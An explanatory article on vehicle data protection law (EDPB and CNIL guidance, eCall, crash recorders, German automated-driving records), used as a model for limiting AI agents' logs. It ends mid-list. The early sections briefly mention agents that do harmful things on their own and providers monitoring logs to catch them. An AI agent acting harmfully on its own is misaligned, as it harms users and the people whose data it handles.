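# Vehicle data protection rules as a model for limiting what AI agents log and keep about users

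## What do data minimisation and purpose limitation require?

Data minimisation and purpose limitation are principles of data protection law. Data minimisation means that an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and purpose limitation means that it may not later use that data for an incompatible purpose. A related principle, storage limitation, requires the organisation to delete the data, or remove whatever identifies a person, once the purpose no longer requires it. European regulators have worked out in some detail what these principles mean for cars that send data to their makers. They have only begun to do so for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts and files on a user's behalf.

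When a driver commutes from home to an office, stopping at a school on the way, a connected car can record its position throughout the trip and how hard the driver brakes and accelerates. The car maker's servers store the trip as a series of positions and times tied to an account. The EDPB's *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a short summary of guidelines from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, lists car makers, insurers and repairers among the outside companies that may receive such data. The EDPB warns that several months of this data can reveal a driver's religion or sexual orientation through the places the driver visits.

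Now the same person asks an AI agent to book a work trip. The agent searches the user's mailbox for the dates and reads the client's invitation, along with a colleague's message about missing the meeting because of an operation. It compares hotels, buys a ticket and sends back an itinerary. The provider's servers may then hold the request, the text of the messages, every search and purchase, and the final answer. Unlike the car's record, which is mostly numbers about one driver, the agent's record contains the words of other people who never dealt with the provider.

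AI providers keep agent records partly to catch people who misuse an agent and agents that do harmful things on their own, which can involve searching across many sessions and users. This use has only a loose counterpart in cars, and whether the rules for vehicle data can also govern agent records depends largely on it.

### Whose data it is, and who answers for it

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the main European text, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name makes a person identifiable, and so can location data or an online identifier. A file of a car's positions contains no names, but a track that starts at the same house each morning points to someone who lives there. The agent's record is more clearly personal data, and it covers more people: the user, the client and the colleague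 with the operation.

The company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, under documented instructions. When the service ends, the processor must delete the data or return it, as the controller chooses, unless a law requires it to keep a copy. A car maker that collects driving data for its own services is a controller. With AI agents, the roles depend more on the arrangement. If a law firm gives its staff an agent, the firm will usually be the controller and the agent's provider its processor. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaches the regulation by deciding purposes and means itself counts as a controller for that use. A provider that reads its customers' logs for its own purposes may therefore become a controller for that use, even if its contract hasn't changed. The GDPR exempts people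 who use an agent for purely personal activity, such as planning a holiday, but it still binds the company that supplies the agent.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes an agent that spots a trip in an employee's calendar and arranges it. The AEPD considers the analysis of purpose and minimisation to be the same whether an office assistant, a hired travel agency or an agent makes the booking. This is a sensible starting point, and the AEPD treats it only as that. The comparison is weaker for the data kept after the booking, because an agent may keep a verbatim copy of everything it read to make the booking, which few office assistants would do.

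Removing names does not by itself take data outside the law. Pseudonymised data can still be linked back to a person using additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. A provider that replaces account names with random codes and locks away the key therefore still holds personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which relates to no identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology available. People in conversation logs often remain identifiable because the text itself contains identifying details. Replacing the user's account name with a random code does not remove, for example, the signature under a colleague's email.

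Since September 2025, whether data counts as personal has also depended on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for every recipient, as Joshi, Brookes and Young summarise the judgment in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (2026). A coded log can therefore be personal data for the provider, which has the key, but anonymous for a research institute that receives a copy and has no realistic way to identify the users. The EDPB took the same view in draft guidelines of July 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

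The definition of personal data is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the narrower definition. Their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing one and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and the 2016 text stands for now.

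### Three limits that hang on one purpose

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. This means the company decides what the data is for before collecting it, tells people, and keeps to that.

Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimisation, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, interprets need strictly, saying that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The requirement that data be adequate, however, can be a reason to keep more. For example, if a booking agent's log omits the price the agent paid, it may not contain enough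 information to settle a complaint about the price.

Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), allows a controller to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, but Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Every use of personal data also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6(1), such as consent, a contract with the person, or legitimate interests that the person's interests do not override.

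Data minimisation can't be applied without a fixed purpose, because the purpose determines which data are necessary. The EDPB gives the example of a company that offers to locate stolen cars. The company needs a car's position only after a theft, so the EDPB rules out continuous tracking "just in case" and allows the car to start transmitting its location once someone has declared it stolen. If the company had instead stated its purpose as "improving safety", data on where drivers brake hard, how fast they take a particular bend and which roads they use at night might all serve that purpose, and a year of data might serve it better than a week. It would then be hard to name a reading from the same sensors that the company did not need. The GDPR's main guard against this is its requirement that purposes be "specified", which works only to the extent that regulators are ready to reject vague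 ones.

### When a company wants to use the data again

Companies often find a second use for data they already hold. If the person consents to the new use, the matter is simple. It is also fairly simple if an EU or national law provides for the use, so long as that law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, such as public security or the prevention of crime. In all other cases Article 6(4) requires the controller to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The article lists five things to consider:

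- any link between the two purposes;
- the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, above all whether it concerns health, beliefs or other special categories, or criminal offences;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

In the trip example, the provider might want to reopen last month's log to find out why the agent bought a ticket for the wrong day. The factors favour this use because it is closely linked to the original purpose, the user would expect it, and the result helps the user. If the provider wants to sell the travel dates to a company that rates people for insurers, nearly every factor counts against it, and encrypting the file on its way to the buyer would not make the sale acceptable. Most real proposals fall between these two cases. The list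 of factors is open-ended and gives no weights, so two careful lawyers can reach different answers on the same facts.

The rules are looser for research. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, and Article 5(1)(e) permits longer storage for the same purposes. The regulation's preamble defines "scientific research" broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, which favours companies that study their own logs. A 2026 working paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, proposes to confirm that reusing data for research needs no additional compatibility test. It also proposes a tighter definition of research that includes independence, a contribution to the public interest and results that others can verify.

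Article 25 requires controllers to apply these principles through data protection by design and by default. Under data protection by design, the controller must build measures such as pseudonymisation into a system, both when it chooses how to process the data and while the system runs. It may take cost, risk and the state of the art into account. Under data protection by default, the system's initial settings must limit processing to the data needed for each specific purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and who can access the data. For example, a driver should not have to search a dashboard menu to stop the collection of data that the service doesn't need. Article 25 binds controllers, but it also affects providers that act as processors, because controllers may hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

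### The Californian version

California has a similar rule, but bases it on consumers' expectations. The state added purpose limitation and data minimisation requirements to its Consumer Privacy Act in 2023, according to *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of a settlement with General Motors. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations (CPPA, 2026) require a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose, which must fit what the consumer would reasonably expect. For example, people expect an app that finds cheap petrol nearby to collect their location, but they don't expect this of a torch app. The business may also pursue another disclosed purpose if it is compatible with the context of collection, but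 it needs consent for anything else.

To assess proportionality, the business must consider not only need but also the possible harm to consumers and any safeguards against it. The CPPA gives automatic deletion within a set period as an example of a safeguard. Tying the purpose to consumers' expectations makes a phrase like "improving safety" harder to interpret broadly, at least on paper, though a clear and prominent notice can change what people expect. California also classes precise location and the contents of a person's email as sensitive information, except email for which the business is the intended recipient. The GDPR's special categories, which cover matters such as health, religion and political opinions, include neither location nor email as such.

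### What an agent remembers and what its operator logs

The language model in an agent has no memory of its own. Developers add memory as a separate component, and the AEPD distinguishes two kinds.

Agent memory is the information an agent keeps from one task to the next so that it can serve the user better. It may hold facts about the user, such as a preference for aisle seats, examples of how earlier tasks went, or working rules the agent has refined. The agent log is the record of what the user asked, what the agent read and did, and what it answered. Operators keep it to run, audit and secure the system. The AEPD counts such logs as a kind of "shadow memory". A user who tells the agent to forget the seat preference may clear it from the agent's memory, while the log of the conversation that mentioned it stays on a server.

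The AEPD regards logs as both a protection and a danger. They let someone trace what an agent did and hold its operator to account. But they can also lead to what it calls "hyper-surveillance" of users, or a company may be tempted to use the contents for something else, such as adjusting its language models. Logs also pool data that nobody meant to combine. If one language model serves an organisation's travel desk, payroll and complaints office, the model's log gathers personal data from all three, and the exposure grows when an outside company runs the model.

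Agent logs also serve different people. Some logging lets the user see what the agent bought, undo a mistake or dispute a charge. Other logging serves safety monitoring, which means checking agent activity for misuse by people or for harmful actions by the agent itself. Both may use the same log entries, so nobody can tell from the log alone which purpose it serves. Under storage limitation, however, the purpose affects how long the log can be kept. The user's purpose ends once the traveller is home and the time for complaints has passed, and the log can then be deleted. Safety monitoring has no such end date, because someone may need to compare an innocent-looking session with fifty others to see a harmful pattern.

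## How do the rules limit the data a car sends out?

The main European text on car data is the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). The board published a draft in January 2020, took comments from industry and motoring groups, and adopted the final version in March 2021. The guidelines set out how the authorities that can fine a car maker interpret the law, but they are not law themselves, and a court can disagree with them. They cover private driving but not employers' monitoring of staff in company cars. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has since gone further on location data with *Utilisation des données de localisation des véhicules connectés* (2026), a recommendation on what companies may do with the positions of privately owned and rented vehicles.

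### Permission to read the car

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 applies to cars alongside the GDPR. Article 5(3) of the directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires a user's consent before anyone stores information in the user's "terminal equipment" or reads information already there. Terminal equipment is equipment that connects, directly or indirectly, to a public telecommunications network. The EDPB counts connected cars as terminal equipment, along with computers and smartphones. A company therefore needs the user's consent to read data stored in the car, even if the data are not personal.

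The directive lets a company read the data without consent if it does so solely to transmit a communication over a network, or if the data is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. For example, a driver who switches on satellite navigation does not have to consent separately to the navigation company reading the car's position.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers only reading data from the car. Anything the company then does with the data needs its own legal ground under the GDPR. The EDPB expects consent to be the ground for both steps in most cases, and a company may ask for both consents with a single tick box, but it may not use a more convenient GDPR ground to weaken the directive's protection. In its comments on the EDPB's draft guidelines, EATA, an alliance of car and telecoms companies, called the double requirement confusing and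 argued that legitimate interests would suit cars better than consent because a car can have many users.

The consent must also be a real choice. A dealer can't hide it in the sales contract, and according to the EDPB's 2026 summary, a customer who refuses data collection must still be able to buy and drive the car.

Under the directive, a company also needs fresh consent, or a law that provides for the new use, before it reuses data read from a car under Article 5(3) for another purpose. The EDPB rules out relying on the GDPR's compatibility test instead, whether the company first read the data with consent or under an exemption. For instance, a maker that collects readings for maintenance may not pass them to an insurer that wants to profile drivers unless the driver agrees. Purpose limitation is therefore stricter for this data than for most personal data, because the data was stored in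 the car.

Consent may not work well in a car. The EDPB warns of "low-quality" consent, given by people who don't know what the car records or can't express their preferences in enough detail. The buyer may consent in the showroom, but the buyer's daughter, a friend who borrows the car and the next owner have not. The CNIL recommends optional driver profiles so that each person can make their own choices, and wants drivers to remain free not to identify themselves. This is a reasonable compromise, though it does little for passengers.

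### Location, biometrics and offences

The EDPB singles out three kinds of data for special care.

A company should collect location data only if the purpose absolutely requires it. If the aim is to detect whether the car is moving, a gyroscope is enough. The car should switch location on only when the driver starts a function that needs it, show an icon while it is on, and let the driver turn it off at any time. The company must also limit how often it reads the position and in how much detail. Data minimisation still applies when the user consents. The EDPB says a weather app, for example, should not read the car's position every second "even with the consent of the data subject".

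Biometric data, such as a fingerprint that unlocks the door, should stay in the car. The EDPB asks manufacturers to encrypt the template (the stored pattern that the car compares with a new scan) and keep it inside the vehicle, and to process the raw scan in real time without saving it. Drivers must also have a non-biometric alternative, such as a key or a code, that places no extra burden on them.

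Offence-related data are readings that could show a driver broke the law, such as speed combined with a precise position, or a record of the car crossing a white line. With few exceptions, the EDPB forbids anyone to process them outside the vehicle. One exception is accident research with volunteers. Researchers may collect a car's speed from moment to moment because they are not trying to catch anyone speeding, though a company with a different purpose could be forbidden to collect the same readings. The EDPB considers five years after the end of the study a reasonable limit for keeping such technical data. It also strongly recommends safeguards such as storing speed and location in separate databases with different encryption keys.

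### Processing inside the car

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asks makers to process data in the car wherever possible, and by default to process only what the vehicle strictly needs to function. A car can use its own sensors to detect that the driver is wasting fuel and show a tip on the dashboard, or vibrate the steering wheel when the driver drifts over a line, without sending any data out. Keeping the data in the car leaves the driver in control of it, gives attackers fewer places to intercept it, and lets the system respond faster.

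Storing data in the car also has risks, because someone may sell the car, or a part of it, with the data still inside. The EDPB therefore recommends a simple delete button for things like navigation history, and says that personal data no longer needed for its original purpose should be deleted when the car is sold. The CNIL adds that if an owner can link a car to a personal account remotely, the owner should be able to unlink it remotely too, which makes it possible to disconnect the account even after handing over the car.

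The EDPB suggests hybrid processing for services that can't run entirely in the car. In this approach, the car or an intermediary turns detailed readings into a simpler result and sends out only that result.

### The insurance case

The EDPB's most detailed example of hybrid processing is an insurance policy priced by how people drive, such as one that gives a discount for gentle braking. The insurer needs the driver's consent to read data from the car, and that consent counts as free only if the insurer also offers a policy without monitoring. The insurer can then rely on the insurance contract as its GDPR ground for any later processing that the contract depends on.

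Sensors record how hard the driver brakes and accelerates. In the arrangement that exposes the least data, a box in the car or an app on the driver's phone turns these readings into a score, and the insurer receives only the score, such as 82 out of 100 for the month.

If the car or phone can't do the calculation, a telematics company (one that collects data from vehicles remotely) may do it on the insurer's behalf. Under the EDPB's approach, the two companies then receive different information. The telematics company receives the driving data in real time, but not policyholders' names or licence plates. The insurer knows who its customers are, but receives only the scores and the total kilometres. If the price depends on distance alone, neither company should have location data.

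Each kind of data also has its own time limit:

| Data | Who holds it | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw driving data | The driver's car or phone, or the telematics company | Until the score has been calculated and the calculation checked |
| Score and total kilometres | The insurer | As long as the service needs them or a law requires |
| Name, payments and other contract data | The insurer | The length of the contract, then in an archive until the time limit for legal claims has passed |

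The split is well designed but has weak points. If the telematics company receives positions as well as braking data, removing names may not protect the driver much, because the routes can still reveal a home address. Early deletion is also a problem, because a driver who disputes a score of 82 six months later may find that nobody still has the readings behind it. The EDPB allows time to check the calculation but does not discuss later disputes. The driver has a right to a copy of the raw data, but this helps only while the data exist.

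### How often, how precisely and how many positions

The EDPB leaves companies to decide how often they need a car's position. The CNIL says they generally need to keep only the latest position, with each new one overwriting the last. A company that wants to keep more must justify it for each purpose. A rental firm that stored a position every 500 metres for every rental could not justify this for fleet management, theft prevention or accident assistance. A private accident-assistance service, however, may usually keep the last three positions, because rescuers need to know which way the car was heading.

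The CNIL also recommends making positions less precise as early as possible, preferably in the car itself. Its recommendations cover databases that serve several purposes. A rental firm, for example, may need precise, regular positions to recover stolen cars, but only a rough position every two hours to check that a car has stayed in the permitted territory. The firm can use one database for both purposes by creating two views, each showing only the data its purpose requires and open only to the staff who work on that purpose. Each purpose has its own time limit for keeping data, and the firm must delete a position once no purpose requires it.

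The French and European texts differ on when a company may collect a car's location to deal with theft. The EDPB's European rule allows collection only after a theft is reported. France's CNIL prefers that too, but accepts that a company's servers may hold the car's latest position throughout the journey, provided that staff can't look at it until a theft or a failure to return the car is known or suspected. Staff must then record why they looked. The French version therefore relies on the company to restrict access to data that the European rule would not let it collect before a reported theft.

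Restrictions on access are hard to enforce without a record of who accessed the data. The CNIL recommends that companies log every time someone views, changes or deletes location data, and keep these logs for six months to a year, or longer if they can show a high risk to the people concerned. The logs should contain no sensitive data. To help investigators trace an attack, the EDPB suggests keeping logs of access to a vehicle's own information system for at most six months. Both authorities therefore accept that security can justify keeping a log for a limited time.

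The CNIL's *Consultation publique sur le projet de recommandation relative à l'utilisation des données* (2026) summarises comments on the French draft from 25 respondents, including car makers, rental fleets and telematics suppliers. Several objected to the latest-position rule because a longer history helps to detect fraud, predict breakdowns and coach drivers. The CNIL kept the rule, noting that companies can still store more if they show they need it.

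The CNIL was stricter about keeping data in case something happens. Two respondents wanted to keep cars' positions for as long as a customer might dispute a parking charge or an accident claim. Another pointed out that criminals use rented cars, for instance in kidnappings, and proposed keeping each car's route until the customer returned it. The CNIL replied that a company may keep data where it has identified and documented a specific risk of a dispute, but may not keep all its customers' data for a hypothetical one. It also cannot rely on its legitimate interests to collect every driver's positions as a precaution against crime. If the police lawfully demand positions that the company already holds, it must hand them over. The EDPB similarly does not accept answering police requests as a purpose in itself.

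In the kidnapping example, the deleted route might have been the best evidence available. The argument for accepting that loss is that keeping such data would be disproportionate to its benefit. The CNIL makes this argument about insurance fraud, where location would help in only a fraction of cases, but the insurer would have to track every car throughout every journey to have it.

The CNIL relaxed one requirement in its draft, that a rental firm get the renter's consent before locating a car to deal with theft. The final text drops that requirement where a missing car would disrupt the rental service because the next customer is waiting for it. The firm also doesn't need the legitimate user's consent if a thief has taken the car, because the car's position no longer relates to that user.

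### Using the data to improve products

Car makers also want driving data to improve their products. The CNIL requires consent for this if the work needs personal data, including pseudonymised data. It considers three years a proportionate limit for keeping the data. A company that already holds location data for another purpose may use it without new consent if it first anonymises the data effectively and the new use is compatible with the old one. For example, a maker that runs a service for finding lost cars could anonymise its customers' location data and use it to map busy areas for its engineers. It would need drivers' consent, however, to collect location data just to anonymise it.

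This option applies in fewer cases than it seems to, because location data are hard to anonymise. In a project that ended in 2023, the CNIL's laboratory showed that it could re-identify people almost automatically from pseudonymised location data obtained from data brokers.

### What the industry objected to

ACEA, the European car makers' association, raised the most practical objection to the European draft. Just Auto's *Connected vehicles not the same as smartphones says EU auto industry* reports that ACEA opposed letting drivers delete all the data in a car. It said garages need fault codes and software versions for repairs, inspectors need them for periodic tests, and makers need them to meet product safety and liability law. This is a strong argument, since a fault code that one owner deletes may concern a problem with the brakes that the next owner needs to know about.

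In its final guidelines, the EDPB does not exempt fault codes or component data by name. It says that users should be able to delete data "taking into account the purpose and the legal basis", and that companies may keep data for as long as EU or national law requires. A carmaker could defend keeping a brake fault code on either ground. But in the same list, the EDPB says that people should be able to permanently delete any personal data before they sell a car, and it does not explain which statement prevails.

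ACEA also wanted the rules to apply only once data leave the vehicle. The EDPB's guidelines nevertheless cover data that stay in the car, and the EDPB expects makers to design in-car systems with privacy in mind even when only the driver uses the data. The CNIL has since said that a maker falls outside the GDPR when the driver chooses to start the processing, controls it and alone benefits from it, and nobody else can access the data afterwards. This gives car makers part of what they asked for and a reason to cut off their own access to the data.

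In its *Response to EDPB draft Guidelines on connected vehicles and mobility-related applications* (2020), DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for digital technology companies, argued that readings about brakes, engine temperature or tyre pressure seldom identify anyone. It wanted data to count as personal only when identification is reasonably likely, not whenever it is possible in theory. The GDPR's wording supports this. The EDPB nevertheless kept engine temperature and tyre pressure among its examples of data that are personal if someone can link them to an individual. The dispute hardly matters for a carmaker that stores the readings under a vehicle identification number tied to a customer account, because they are already linked to a person. It matters more for a parts supplier that receives only the readings. Leaseurope's *Guidelines on data use in connected vehicles* (2021) shows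 that the leasing industry was still unhappy with this point after the final text appeared. The German motoring club ADAC (2020) had wanted the EDPB to go further and treat all data in connected vehicles as personal.

DIGITALEUROPE had less success elsewhere. It complained that the draft neglected maintenance, safety and vehicle control. The five worked cases in the final guidelines concern insurance, parking, emergency calls, accident research and theft, so the gap remains. DIGITALEUROPE also saw no legal basis for the ban on processing offence-related data outside the car, because the GDPR's rule on criminal data covers actual convictions and offences, not readings from which someone might infer an offence. The EDPB kept the ban. The final version did drop the draft's case on rental car dashboards, where DIGITALEUROPE had argued that the rental company processes no data.

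### China's rules and the EU Data Act

China's provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, encourage companies to follow four principles but do not oblige them to. Companies should process data inside the car unless they really need to send it out, leave collection off at the start of each drive unless the driver has chosen otherwise, use cameras and radar no more precise than the function requires, and mask or anonymise data as far as possible. The first three closely match the European guidance, though the principle of leaving collection off by default is arguably stricter in China because it applies afresh to every journey.

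The EU's Data Act, by contrast, makes a car's data easier to share. Since September 2025, users of connected products, including cars, have had the right to obtain the data the product generates and to have the maker pass it to someone else, such as an independent garage. The aim is to stop makers from keeping useful data to themselves. The GDPR still applies, so a car's owner can't simply demand a record of another driver's trips. But each transfer creates another copy, and both the garage and the maker then have to follow the limits on use and storage.

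### The vehicle rules

Taken together, the European and French guidance yields ten rules. Emergency calls and crash recorders have separate legislation.

1. **Ask first.** A company needs the user's consent to read data from the car, unless the data are strictly necessary for a service the user requested or serve only to transmit a communication.
2. **Leave a real choice.** A driver who refuses optional data collection can still buy and use the car.
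3. **Process locally.** The car does the calculation where it can, and sends out the result instead of the raw readings.
4. **Wait for a trigger.** If a company needs data only after an event such as a theft, it collects them after that event. France also allows it to hold the latest position under lock until then.
5. **Match detail to purpose.** The company justifies how often it takes a reading and how precise the reading is, even if the user has consented.
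6. **Separate identity from behaviour.** Where an intermediary handles raw data, it does not learn who the driver is, and the company that knows the driver receives only the result.
7. **Delete in stages.** Raw data go once the company has calculated and checked the result. The result goes when the service no longer needs it, unless a law requires the company to keep it.
8. **Get new permission for new uses.** A company needs fresh consent or a specific law to reuse personal data read from the car. In France it may reuse effectively anonymised data for a compatible purpose.
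9. **Do not stockpile.** A company may not keep everyone's data in case a dispute or a crime occurs later.
10. **Control and record access.** Staff see only what their task requires, and the company logs who looked at location data and keeps those access logs for a limited time, normally no more than a year.

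## What may a car record for safety?

The rule against stockpiling is hardest to defend after a crash. A car's speed three seconds before an impact cannot be recovered unless the car was already measuring it, and nobody knows in advance which car will crash. European, American and German laws therefore allow or require cars to keep certain safety records, but the laws limit what starts each record and what it contains.

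### Emergency calls

After a severe accident, the EU's eCall system dials 112, the European emergency number. *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* has required eCall in new types of car and van since 31 March 2018. Sensors start the call automatically, or someone in the car can start it by pressing a button. The car then sends a short data message to the emergency call centre and opens a voice line between the centre and the people inside.

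The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/78* (2017) contains a template for what makers must tell owners. The system may process the vehicle identification number, the vehicle's type (car or van), its power source, its last three locations and direction of travel, and a time-stamped log of the automatic activation. These details help rescuers, such as a fire crew that needs to know whether a car is petrol or electric before cutting into it. The template leaves a line for "any additional data", but the 2015 regulation forbids the system from transmitting anything beyond the standard message.

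Until a call starts, the system does not communicate and nobody outside it can read its memory. It constantly overwrites the car's old positions and keeps at most the last three, which is also the number the CNIL usually allows private accident-assistance services. After a call starts, the system may keep its activity log for at most 13 hours. The data may be used only to handle the emergency and must be deleted as soon as they are no longer needed for it.

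eCall is on by default and does not depend on consent, because its legal ground is the protection of people's vital interests. Commercial assistance services do need the owner's explicit consent. A maker that offers one must design the car so that no personal data can pass between that service and eCall. The regulation also provides for tests of this separation, so an approval authority can check one part of purpose limitation before the car goes on sale.

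### Crash recorders in the EU

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of driving data around a crash. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) defines it as a system with the "only purpose" of recording crash-related information and does not let drivers switch it off. The EU applies the technical details set out in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

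While the car is moving, the recorder holds recent readings in temporary memory and continuously overwrites them. It saves them permanently only if one of these things happens:

- the car's forward or sideways speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds;
- an airbag or other restraint that can't be reset goes off;
- a system that protects pedestrians in a collision, such as a bonnet that pops up, activates.

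Hard braking alone doesn't normally trigger a recording. Even at a deceleration of 1 g, about the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road, speed falls by only about 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds.

The saved file contains measurements such as speed, accelerator, brake and steering, taken twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. It also shows whether automatic emergency braking or lane-keeping was active. The recorder reads seat belt status once, one second before impact. During the crash, it measures the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second.

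UNECE leaves out audio, video, location, the driver's identity, and the date and time. Instead of a date, the recorder counts the car's starts since the recorder's first use. It records this count at the crash and again when someone reads the data, so an investigator can tell how many starts ago the crash happened, but not on which day.

The recorder must be able to store at least three events. When the memory is full, a new event replaces an older one, but the recorder locks the record if an airbag or pedestrian protection system has activated. UNECE sets no time limit for deletion, so the record of a minor bump may stay in the car for years if nothing replaces it. That would be hard to justify if the record named the driver.

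EU law therefore relies on keeping the file anonymous. The recorder must not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that could identify the individual car or its owner. It does store the car's exact type and version, because researchers need these to compare safety equipment. National authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis, including the approval of vehicle systems.

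The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) makes the file available through a physical port in the car, or directly from the recorder if the crash has broken the port. It forbids wireless access. These rules have applied to new types of car and van since July 2022 and to all new cars and vans since July 2024. According to the EUDARTS Group, similar requirements began to apply to new types of truck and bus in January 2026.

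These rules protect files in a research database better than they protect a driver at the roadside, because an investigator who connects a reader to a wrecked car already knows which car it is, even if the file doesn't identify it. But reading the data requires physical access to the car, so a company can't use the recorder to collect files remotely from a whole fleet.

EU law is stricter for systems that detect a drowsy or distracted driver. These systems must delete data immediately after processing it and never make it available to third parties. A warning only has to work at the moment of danger, so the system does not need to keep a record for investigators.

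### The American recorder

US rules do not require carmakers to fit a recorder, but set standards for those that do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have a compliant one. Every compliant recorder must save 15 items, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024). Three of these are series of readings from before the crash: speed, accelerator position and whether the driver was braking. Four other series, including steering and engine speed, must follow the same timing rules if the carmaker chooses to record them.

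For years the US standard, like the UN one, was five seconds of data at two readings a second. Congress then told NHTSA to find out how much time crash investigators need and to set the recording period accordingly. NHTSA commissioned researchers at Virginia Tech, who first looked at real crashes. In 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where a car left the road, the recorder missed the moment the driver began to steer away.

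The researchers then used data from instrumented cars in everyday traffic to measure how long drivers' actions last. Twenty seconds covered 90% of the cases. Without intersections, which a driver may take many seconds to approach and cross, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

In December 2024, NHTSA raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Counting the initial reading, each series grows from 11 readings to 201, and the seven together grow from 77 to 1,407, which is still a tiny file.

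The US rule is a good example of how to set a limit under data minimisation, though it does not use the term. The regulator, NHTSA, first asked why cars crash, then measured how much data it would take to find out. It found that it needed more data, which minimisation can require because data must also be adequate. The evidence for the benefit is weaker, because NHTSA could not estimate how many deaths or injuries the longer recordings would prevent.

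Car makers said the new rule would require larger memories and backup power supplies, and some might disable their recorders if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the rule, which now applies to 25% of each large maker's recorder-equipped vehicles built in the year from September 2028, and to all those built from September 2031. Road safety campaigners opposed the delay, arguing that most of the work was in software and needed little extra memory.

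The US fields are a minimum, so a recorder may hold more. General Motors counted 46 pre-crash measurements when it estimated the memory it would need. UNECE also sets minimum requirements and lets makers add data elements, but in the EU the ban on identifying the car or owner limits what they can add.

US law protects the driver mainly by controlling access. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorder's data belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the person leasing it. According to the National Law Review, others may read the data only with a court or administrative authorisation, with consent, for a federal investigation, for emergency medical care, or for traffic safety research that does not disclose personal details. Lawyers can therefore use the data to argue over who caused a crash.

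The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act requires the consent of "an owner", not necessarily the person who owned the car when it crashed. A driver whose insurer takes over the wreck may therefore lose control of its data. The Act also covers only data kept by the event data recorder, not the position history on a carmaker's server.

### Recording who was driving

When a car can drive itself for part of a journey, investigators need to know whether the person or the system was in control. A crash recorder alone may not show this, so regulators have added a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) describes a UN group's work on both kinds of recorder. The work aimed to establish the cause of a crash and the status of the automated system and the driver.

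UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on certain roads but may prompt the driver to take over. The car's Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) records when someone switches lane keeping on or off, when the car prompts the driver to take over, and when an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, as well as detected collisions and serious failures. Each entry gives the kind of event, the reason where relevant, and the date and time. The regulation does not require the DSSAD to save the car's route or any video.

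The entries stay in the car, where investigators can read them through a standard interface. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, but national or regional law sets how long the data must remain available and who may have them. In June 2025 the UN's vehicle regulation forum endorsed wider guidance on these recorders, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). A UN working group has since moved that guidance into annexes of the planned rules for automated driving systems.

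A DSSAD can also make the ordinary crash recorder's data less anonymous. It logs the date and time at which the crash recorder triggered, which the crash recorder itself leaves out. Someone with both files could match them and work out when the crash happened, even if each recorder meets its own privacy rules.

### The German rules

Germany also requires cars with a highly or fully automated driving function to record location. Under section 63a of its Road Traffic Act, these cars must save their position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. If a driver turns the system on when joining the motorway and off at the exit, the law requires the car to save only those two positions. But six months of such records from a daily commute would still show a clear routine.

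These data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident. Authorities that deal with traffic offences may request only the data they need to establish who or what was in control. If other people need the data for a legal claim after an accident involving the car, its registered keeper must arrange for them to receive the data. Accident researchers may receive the data in anonymised form.

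Under Section 63a, cars therefore store some data about every driver it covers in case a dispute arises, although the CNIL does not let a rental firm keep all its customers' positions for that reason. The German record has a stronger legal basis because parliament chose which data to keep and for how long, whereas a rental firm would be deciding for itself. Drivers still lose some privacy on journeys where nothing goes wrong.

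Section 1g covers vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas, under the supervision of a person who can intervene from outside. It lists 13 kinds of data, which fall into four broad groups:

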